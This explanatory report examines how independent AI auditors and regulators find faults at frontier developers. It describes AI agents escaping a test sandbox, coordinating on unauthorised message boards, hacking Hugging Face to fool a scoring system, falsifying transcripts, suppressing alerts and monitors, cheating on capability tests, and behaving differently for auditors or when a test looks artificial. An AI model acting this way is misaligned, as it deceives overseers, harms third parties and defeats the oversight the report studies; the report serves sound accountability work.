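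Restricting what a report can cover can hide more than redacting it. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose the internal model deceives its users in 12% of Transluce's tests and the public model in 2%. Transluce could publish only the 2% figure, and OpenAI wouldn't have to claim that the 12% figure was unfavourable or ask for a redaction.

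Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes about access and redactions that OpenAI's executives haven't resolved. Reporting to the committee is useful because it has the authority to make the company fix a fault, but it is still part of OpenAI's own governance. Sending the full report to a regulator at the same time, as the FRONTIER Act would require licensed verifiers to do, would be a stronger protection.

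*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is standard practice for security holes, because publishing them early would help attackers. But the delay needs a fixed limit, such as 90 days, or a company could postpone publication by not finishing the repair. A finding that managers ignored a warning doesn't help attackers, so it needs no delay.

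Readers can look for a few signs that a company has removed secrets and not bad news:

- The conclusion is still there, even if some of the evidence isn't.
- The evaluator says where it removed something, gives the general reason and says whether this changes what readers can conclude.
- Someone outside the company has read the full version and confirms that the public one is a fair summary.
- The redactions don't fall mainly on unfavourable findings.

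The last sign takes some care to interpret. Suppose a report has 20 favourable findings and 10 unfavourable ones, and the company removes evidence from 2 of the favourable findings and 6 of the unfavourable ones. Those rates, 10% and 60%, look suspicious. But if 4 of the 6 were security holes that the company hadn't yet patched, they had to stay secret for a while. Without those 4, the rate for unfavourable findings is 2 out of 6, or 33%, and with so few findings the remaining gap could easily be chance. A reader can work this out only if the evaluator lists the redactions and the reasons for them.

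METR's right to publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions is probably the term now in use that best protects an unwelcome finding, followed by Apollo's right to explain the effect of what OpenAI removes. Refusing payment helps less, because an unpaid assessor can still sign a contract that stops it from publishing. None of these terms requires the developer to invite the assessor back after a harsh report. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lasts four months and its agreement with Transluce lasts six weeks, so both assessors will soon need OpenAI's goodwill again.

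### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who have no contract with a developer aren't bound by a redaction clause. They can test a public model and publish whatever they find. But the developer can close their accounts and may have grounds to sue them.

Safety researchers have to try to get around a model's safeguards, but developers' terms of use often ban this. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that these bans discourage honest research. They want developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow sensible rules for disclosing what they find. They also want researchers to be protected from losing their accounts, perhaps through vetting by universities or other independent bodies, and to have a fair way to appeal suspensions.

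The second promise matters because a company can stop the research without going to court. If it suspends a researcher's account halfway through a six-month study, the researcher may lose the study even though nobody has broken a law.

American law only partly protects auditors. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a study of whether a chatbot encourages emotional dependence may not count as security research. In 2024 copyright officials declined to create an exemption for research on generative AI, partly because they thought the main obstacle to such research was companies' control over access to their platforms.

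A safe harbour would need limits. If a researcher asks an AI agent to attack a test network and the agent breaks into a real hospital's network, the developer's promise not to sue wouldn't stop the hospital from suing. A developer also shouldn't have to tolerate someone who steals customers' data under the pretext of research. Longpre and colleagues' conditions on good faith and disclosure deal with such theft, but researchers would still have to keep their tests from reaching other people's systems.

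Even a generous safe harbour wouldn't help outsiders test a model that only the company's staff can use. Transluce will be able to test such a model at OpenAI but won't be able to tell the public what it finds. Apollo's terms look better here because one of its two reports will cover internal use, but OpenAI chooses which models Apollo sees.

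## What auditors and regulators have found at AI companies so far

The assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 are too recent to judge. But METR examined four frontier developers that spring, and that summer it helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. State officials have since looked into the same attack, so we can compare what one company showed METR with what it showed the officials. In an earlier case from New York, we can also compare a regulator's findings with those of auditors who checked the same companies.

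### Four developers in the spring

METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. All four companies gave METR the access described earlier, and Anthropic also let a METR researcher work inside the company for weeks.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They couldn't have hidden a large one from a company actively investigating, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

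METR's evidence about motive came largely from incidents it gathered from public documents, its own tests and the companies' private reports. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. The agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much worse at strategy and stealth.

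A researcher at Anthropic tested the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. Posing as a misbehaving agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. A real agent would have found this much harder, because today's most advanced models reason through difficult problems in writing that a monitor can read. METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

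The exercise METR describes at Anthropic is a good example of an audit finding a weakness that regulators would probably have missed. In spring 2026 no AI regulator had the power to place someone inside a developer to attack its monitoring, and the developer's public reports would probably not have revealed the weakness. But METR describes no such exercise at the other three companies, so this one provides little evidence about their monitoring.

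METR relied on the companies' own statements for some of the other evidence, including that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. The companies also decided which incidents to report privately, so METR's conclusions could be too optimistic if a company withheld its worst incident. METR also left some unflattering claims out of its report, and any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

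### The first signs of trouble at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack came two months later. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that on 26 June, before the attack, some agents inside OpenAI gained administrator control of an internal service that supplied them with software. Agents were also using the service to leave each other messages, which OpenAI had not authorised.

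On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it broke down, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, dealt with the weakness that had given the agents control, and switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages. On 7 July OpenAI allowed its experiments to resume, including a large run of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. By 8 July agents were leaving messages again.

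OpenAI's staff therefore saw part of the problem before anyone else. They fixed a technical weakness but didn't stop the agents from cooperating without permission. Several OpenAI researchers later told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, though it isn't clear how many people at the company knew this before the attack. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

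### How the attack came to light

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its agents were responsible, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

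No auditor or regulator helped find the attack. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed it because intruders were inside its systems. Victims will often be the first to notice a fault of this kind, but they can't help when the fault stays inside the developer or when their security is weaker than Hugging Face's.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The investigators concluded that the agents had probably been looking for the solutions to their test, and OpenAI's first account gave a similar motive. That was a reasonable inference from the agents' actions, but finding out more about their motive required reading their reasoning, which only OpenAI had.

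### What the outside investigators learned

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company and published their report on 26 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board.

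About 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, running without its usual filters against hacking.

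The test itself helped cause the attack on Hugging Face. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the right answers. But they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they tried to learn how it worked and how to fool it. That effort led to the attack. The scoring system made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

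Wijk and colleagues therefore concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scoring, rather than to steal answers. This means a developer can't concentrate only on keeping the answers out of reach, because agents that try to fool the scoring system also threaten the developer's test results and logs.

The investigators also found that the agents had organised themselves. Some assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. An outsider with only Hugging Face's records would have struggled to see any of this. It's less clear how much OpenAI would have found alone, because its investigation was still under way at the time and its published report drew partly on the outsiders' work.

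### Records that the agents had falsified

Audits tend to work best where auditors can check records, but some of these agents had tampered with theirs. In a summary for Redwood under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, showed false results because an agent had deliberately disguised what it was doing. All the cases the investigators found were small trials and easy to spot. Greenblatt adds that the agents' deception seemed aimed mostly at the automatic scoring system and only rarely at people.

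A successful forgery might leave nothing for an investigator to notice. Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents had managed one, the transcripts would probably also contain cruder attempts at serious tampering, and the researchers saw none. The argument is sensible, but as they acknowledge, it can't rule out an undetected forgery.

Agents could also have tampered with the message board. They had gained administrator control of the computers that ran it by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy it until 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, because they had seen agents try and fail to delete messages, and because the agents had little reason to change them. The investigators couldn't check directly because they didn't have the transcripts from the days when the agents had the most control.

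They did find a good way to test whether they had most of the evidence. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Other auditors could use the same technique. To hide an agent, someone would have to alter the board and the transcripts consistently, although in this case both came from OpenAI.

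Another problem with the evidence was that the AI agents that did much of the investigators' analysis were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. One analysis agent failed to make clear that an attacking agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying but couldn't rule it out.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agents' takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems continued until about 19 July, so the investigators examined only part of what the agents had done.

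They had agreed to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for incidents like this. OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was worth asking, and the answer was yes, but it also directs some of the blame away from OpenAI. The agreement ruled out several questions that the public would probably care about more:

- Was the attack part of a wider pattern?
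- How did the behaviour arise in training?
- Did OpenAI's safeguards work?
- Were its own investigation and planned repairs any good?

OpenAI was more generous with evidence within those limits. It had planned a two-day visit, during which it supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. They substantially expanded and revised their report. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but it was free to refuse the extra visits, and the report would have been much poorer without them.

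The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers but could not run experiments on the model most responsible for the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, which was a reasonable precaution, and said that its own researchers could no longer use it either.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. A private version of the report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The report opens with a statement that, apart from what the text notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR and Redwood's separate review of OpenAI's monitoring gave readers no such assurance.

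Neither organisation took a fee from OpenAI, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis. They also wrote that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their choices about wording and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions.

Some readers argued against calling the report independent. OpenAI had set the dates, agreed the questions and kept the right to remove text, and it could choose not to invite anyone after the next incident. These objections are serious, but the published findings were still uncomfortable for OpenAI, since they showed hundreds of its agents attacking another company together and tampering with records. The terms seem to have limited what the report covered more than they softened its findings. Its account of the agents' behaviour is fairly trustworthy, but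 it contains little information about OpenAI's safeguards.

### Why California's reporting law didn't help

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, did not require OpenAI to report the attack. According to KQED, the duty to report covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the type of safety test OpenAI was running. Even a required report would have gone to the state's emergency services office, not directly to the public.

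It is sensible to exclude tests from reporting, because developers try to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and officials would learn little from a report every time they succeeded. But the exclusion makes much less sense once a test harms a real company. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders, or had kept quiet about them, the state might never have learned of the attack.

KQED also points out that, under the law, nobody can tell how often models escape during development at companies that don't disclose it. In July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly reported such failures. Their being the only two may have reflected their openness as much as their safety, because their rivals had no duty to report similar cases.

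### The states investigate

After OpenAI's disclosure, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model, although the model had escaped from an internal test. This small error suggests why officials need people who know how developers work. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

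California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), or in October, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. On 16 November he sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, which in California law means harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

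According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the time of the lawsuit, it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. If both figures are right, OpenAI had not publicly reported at least 53 of them, or about two-thirds. NPR reports that the total also exceeds the number outside researchers had found independently.

IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these 80 cases itself and that some may have been minor, so the number doesn't mean that its agents carried out 80 attacks. A company that searches its logs carefully will also find more incidents than one that doesn't, so we can't conclude from OpenAI's count that it controls its agents worse than its rivals do.

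CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs, before the attack, that its agents had escaped. METR and Redwood's timeline partly supports this, since OpenAI had investigated trouble with its agents the week before. But the timeline also shows that the company paused some tests and fixed a weakness, which suggests it did not ignore the signs entirely.

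The state also alleges that an agent escaped from a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. It says that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that's true, the monitoring worked but the response was slow, and an auditor who tested only the monitoring would have missed the problem.

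OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. Its spokesperson lists the company's efforts since the attack, including a technical report, a separate independent report, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also says OpenAI has worked constructively with the attorney general and will continue to do so. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

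The independent report was presumably the one by METR and Redwood. OpenAI can fairly cite it as evidence that the company gave outsiders access. But the report did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, which are central to the lawsuit, so citing it in the company's defence could give false assurance.

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both of the OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The court might count violations quite differently. The Associated Press reports that California also wants OpenAI ordered to change how it tests its models and to give up profits. Either order would probably matter more to the company than the penalty.

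### What OpenAI showed each of them

OpenAI's conduct is one of the few direct tests of the prediction that companies are more open with an assessor they trust than with an official who can punish them.

Between 29 July and 16 August, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Smalley reports that California says its subpoenas produced "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI still hadn't answered the state's detailed questions when Bonta sued.

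This appears to support the prediction, but only one side has described what California received, and it did so in a lawsuit. The two requests also differed in scope, since METR and Redwood had agreed to study one incident within dates OpenAI chose, while California wanted to know about every incident. A company expecting a lawsuit will usually let its lawyers decide what to hand over, and it might be more open with an inspector on a routine visit.

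The state did learn the total, more than 80, which no auditor had published. That number may be more useful than another thousand transcripts from July for judging whether OpenAI had a general problem controlling its agents. METR and Redwood's agreement had kept them from investigating that question.

The private investigators, METR and Redwood, obtained much more detail about one incident, while the state obtained a wider but much shallower view. California can now ask a judge to make OpenAI produce more evidence, which METR and Redwood could never do. It would help the state to have people who could read the transcripts if it obtained them. The complaint's figure of about 700 attacking agents matches the one METR and Redwood had already published.

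### Incidents elsewhere

Developers have found many of the other known incidents themselves, probably because they have the logs. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta both said they had found their AI systems breaking into places they shouldn't have been. The day before it admitted to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after it escaped from a test and posted material on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to NPR, outside researchers as well as OpenAI discovered further cases after July in which the company's agents had communicated or used websites in ways it didn't intend.

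In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's account of California's complaint. A METR researcher had done much the same to Anthropic's monitors in the spring, so that exercise had identified a realistic weakness, although at a different company. METR and Redwood also reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring after examining it in July and August, but public accounts don't show whether their work led to the October discovery.

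Britain's AI Security Institute has also published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. Wijk and colleagues link to it when they say that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards too. This evidence is useful because OpenAI's terms prevented METR and Redwood from investigating whether the July attack belonged to a wider pattern. A government body that tests models from several companies is well placed to notice when the same behaviour appears in more than one of them, though it still needs a developer's cooperation to find out why.

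### New York's hiring law

New York City provides a clearer comparison of how many faults two checkers found. Its Local Law 144 says that employers using automated tools to screen job applicants must have the tools independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

Auditors for New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli then checked the department's work. Their audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, and they published their findings in December 2025.

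RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) says that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the department had missed. The department had found one.

The department's true share could be even lower, because the auditors may have missed some violations too. If there were 18 violations in all, the auditors' added detection would be 17/18, or 94%. If there were 36, and the department and the auditors both missed the same 18, it would be 17/36, or 47%. Some of the potential violations might also turn out to be lawful. Even so, modest errors in the count wouldn't remove a gap of 17 to 1.

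DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that state auditors called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reproduced by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit.

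Applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain, and without complaints the department had less reason to investigate. An employer that ignored the law could be harder to catch than one that published a poor audit.

The case shows that a second team can find many faults that a regulator missed at the same companies. It doesn't show that private auditors are better than public officials, because the comptroller's auditors are public officials too. The private audits that the law required were no substitute for enforcement, since some employers didn't publish one. Judging a frontier model is far harder than checking whether an employer has posted an audit, so a regulator that struggles with that check would probably do worse at judging a model.

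### Who found, explained and could demand answers

| Case | Who noticed first | Who explained it | Who could compel an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring at Anthropic, spring 2026 | METR | METR | Nobody at the time |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, though OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs | Hugging Face and OpenAI for the break-in; METR and Redwood for the agents' behaviour | State attorneys general |
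| More than 80 alleged losses of control at OpenAI | Mostly unclear | Nobody yet, for most of them | California, through the court |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Anthropic | The European Commission |
| New York hiring tools | The state comptroller's auditors, in 17 of 18 potential cases | The same auditors | The city department |

METR's test at Anthropic is the clearest case of a private auditor finding a fault that officials were in no position to find. Hugging Face had already found the attack against it, but the auditors uncovered the coordination and falsified records behind the attack, which no regulator had reported.

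The European Commission has the firmest legal basis for questioning Anthropic about its tests, but it learned of some incidents from the press. California has a court's help and may eventually get a fuller account of OpenAI's other incidents than any auditor has. New York City's department already had the power to enforce its law at all 32 companies and found one potential violation.

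## Whether auditors have the staff, time and methods to find faults

METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring took one researcher three weeks, according to METR's *Updates*. The review of OpenAI's monitoring took two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, three weeks. Both found weaknesses that were new to the companies' outside reviewers, so a very small team can find real faults in a company with thousands of employees. Showing that few serious faults remain, which is what most people want to learn from an audit, is much harder for a small team.

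### Money and people

METR clearly has much more money than it did in 2024, and more staff. In October 2024 it announced about $17 million from a group of donors (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024), and in August 2026 it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Either sum may cover several years, so they don't show how fast its annual budget grew. METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. In November 2026 it listed at least 25 technical staff on its website, besides people in operations and other roles.

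Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the nonprofit struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. Other evaluators may be worse off. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said that "the problem, as always, is money", because nobody has settled who will pay evaluators to do this work.

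Auditors have to spend some of their money on security. In March 2026 attackers stole a key from METR and used it to run up charges on public AI models. In May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. An auditor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, and each new employee with access adds to the risk.

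Regulators are short of people as well. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, says the EU AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce the safety standards it is responsible for, and that non-profits have stepped in to help. It said this while explaining its grants to those non-profits, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. One of the grants gave $500,000 to FAR.AI, a research group that had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly to do so. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

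METR has a paid contract to advise the AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and the UK AI Security Institute is one of its donors. This is a sensible way for officials to get scarce expertise, but it makes auditors and regulators less independent of each other. If METR teaches officials how to look for a kind of fault, they will probably miss the same cases that METR misses, so a second check will add less than it seems to.

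### How many auditors it would take

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose five frontier developers each release six models a year, and auditors spend 40 person-days on each release. The audits would take 1,200 person-days a year (5 × 6 × 40). If an auditor works 220 days a year, six full-time auditors could review every release. METR alone could probably supply that many.

However, forty person-days is at the low end even for AAL-1, the lightest of the proposed assurance levels. Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI will take its team of six about 440 person-days but cover only one kind of risk. Keeping six auditors at each of the five developers all year would take 30 people. If each developer has 30 development roles and each audit team has one auditor per role, as Chiodo recommends, the five teams would need 150 people.

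| Type of audit | Auditors per developer | Auditors for five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 person-days on each of six releases | About 1 | 5 to 6 |
| A team of six, all year | 6 | 30 |
| A counterpart for each of 30 roles, all year | 30 | 150 |

Paying 150 auditors seems feasible. If each cost $500,000 a year, including computing, METR's $71 million would pay for 142 for a year. The $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest over five years would pay for 800 a year, although Accenture has the conflict of interest described earlier. Finding 150 people with the right skills would be harder. A shortage of auditors will therefore make audits less thorough well before it limits how many companies can say they have been audited.

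METR seems to have already had to choose between reporting on individual models and doing other reviews. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports on individual models or pairs of models in 2025 but only two in 2026. In 2026 METR also carried out two broader assessments of developers' risks and reviewed four of Anthropic's risk assessments. This shift is probably a better use of its time, but it leaves more new models without a METR report.

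### Roles that nobody on the audit team understands

Chiodo went further, telling Krywko that nobody can audit a development role that has no counterpart on the audit team. Taken literally, this is too strong, because an auditor can notice missing training logs or an unsigned release form without knowing how to train a model. But some faults take a specialist to spot. A generalist could read the rules for rewarding a model during training and not realise that one of them rewards the model for hiding failed attempts.

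How much this matters depends on how badly auditors do outside their own specialism. In the invented example near the start, the auditor recognised 60% of the faults it saw evidence of and caught 27% of all faults. Suppose the faults are spread evenly over 30 roles, and the audit team has specialists in only six. If the team recognises 60% of the faults it sees evidence of in those six roles and 20% in the others, it recognises (6 × 0.6 + 24 × 0.2) / 30 = 0.28, or 28%, overall. With the example's other figures unchanged, it catches 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.28 × 0.8, or about 12.5%, of all faults, slightly less than the regulator caught in the same example.

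If Chiodo were exactly right and the team recognised nothing outside its six roles, it would catch only about 5%. A small team can do better than either figure by choosing its specialists well. If half the faults lay in the six roles it covered, and it recognised 20% of the rest, it would catch about 18%. Its report should still list the roles it couldn't assess, because readers may otherwise assume it covered them all.

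### Days instead of weeks

Auditors also need time with the model. Some testers were getting days instead of weeks before a release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit.

METR's standard measurement of a model's abilities takes at least one to two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first set up access and choose software that lets the model use tools. They run the model six times on each task, fix whatever breaks, and have several people check the runs that look like cheating. A tester with three days would have to cut some of this work, possibly the checking, since it comes last.

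Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testing periods are short and access is restricted because companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". If he's right, a law setting a minimum testing period could give testers more time, but more funding wouldn't. The month of early access that the US government asked for in June would be far longer than some private testers were getting.

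### Models that respond to who is asking

Even with plenty of time, an auditor learns little if the model treats auditors differently from other users. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, describes the August 2026 Transluce experiment mentioned earlier. The researchers gave two of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models the same tasks under 280 identities. The prompts differed only in details about the user, mainly an e-mail address and a short note giving the person's name and work.

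The identities came in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the general public. Comparing the first two groups separates the effect of a famous name from the effect of the employer. The models had four tasks:

- say what they would do in an ethical dilemma, and how confident they were that they would really do it
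- estimate their chance of solving a very hard exam question
- grade an AI's answer out of 10
- respond to a request that might or might not be harmful

The right answer to the first three shouldn't depend on who is asking, though it might for the fourth, since a safety researcher can have a good reason for an alarming request. When the person asking was a well-known AI figure rather than a member of the general public, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour was on average 1.4 percentage points lower, its estimated chance of solving the exam questions 1.5 points lower, and its grades 0.11 points out of 10 lower. These differences are statistically reliable but too small to change the conclusion of most audits.

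Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was suspicious of her borderline requests 7.3 points less often. When the user appeared to be Emily Bender, a linguist and well-known critic of the industry, it was suspicious 14 points more often. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone had sought this treatment, but an auditor known as a critic might still see different behaviour from one the company regards as a friend.

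The effect also appears in models other than Claude Sonnet. In a smaller test of 24 models from six families, Askell's identity lowered the confidence of 22, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

The effect is harder to see in newer models because their written reasoning rarely mentions the user. The user came up in 64% of reasoning records from the Chinese model GLM-4.6 and 30% of those from Claude Opus 4.5. For the latest Claude and GPT models the figure was under 3%, yet their answers still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. Most of the effect on Claude's confidence remained when its reasoning was switched off. An auditor who relied on reading a model's reasoning could therefore miss the effect completely.

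The study is a limited guide to audits. The researchers used tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. Several tasks with more clear-cut answers had shown none, including one in which the model judged whether an AI had cheated. The study's tasks were also short, so the effect on an agent that works for hours could be larger or smaller.

An auditor could run each test under several identities and compare the results, but that requires many sessions. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of sessions with auditors and 10% with ordinary users. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, an auditor needs about 430 sessions of each kind. If the rates are 5% and 6%, the auditor needs about 8,200 of each. An auditor with a few days and a shared connection might manage the first comparison but probably not the second.

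Changing the auditor's name also won't help if the test looks artificial. METR's *Notes* describe a study from November 2026 in which AI agents explored 19 tests of models' behaviour and 36 tests of their abilities. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a behaviour test could pass all 19. Steinhardt told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this problem.

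### Tests that models outgrow

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR runs the model on many tasks, fits a curve relating its success rate to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

To find that point reliably, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. In January 2026 it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But none takes longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

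In June 2026 METR obtained three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests:

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tests can measure |

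All three estimates come from the same runs. There were only 31 long tasks, so rescoring three of them changes the success rate on long tasks by about 10 percentage points, which can shift the curve considerably. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond the state of the art, basing this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in AI. That judgement is reasonable but much less independent than a measurement would have been.

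The same tests did reveal a fault. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. Tests can show how a model misbehaves even when they are too easy to measure what it can do.

The uncertainty matters most when a safety policy depends on a number. METR estimated in March 2026 that the choice of tasks alone can often double or halve a measured time horizon. Suppose a developer promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 20 hours, and an auditor measured 18. The true figure could easily be from 9 to 36 hours, so the auditor couldn't say whether the developer had broken its promise. Thomas Kwa wrote for METR in January that he had no idea whether one Claude model's true time horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

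METR could write longer tasks, but it usually pays skilled people to attempt each one to learn how long it takes. If three people each attempted 50 tasks of 100 hours, they would need 15,000 hours, or about eight and a half years of one person's work. The new tasks would also soon become too easy for AI. Business Standard reports METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. At that rate, raising the longest task from 30 hours to 240 would keep METR ahead for only 21 months, and METR suggested in 2025 that progress might have sped up.

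Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a suitably hard test of hacking ability would need unpublished security holes, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, and EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

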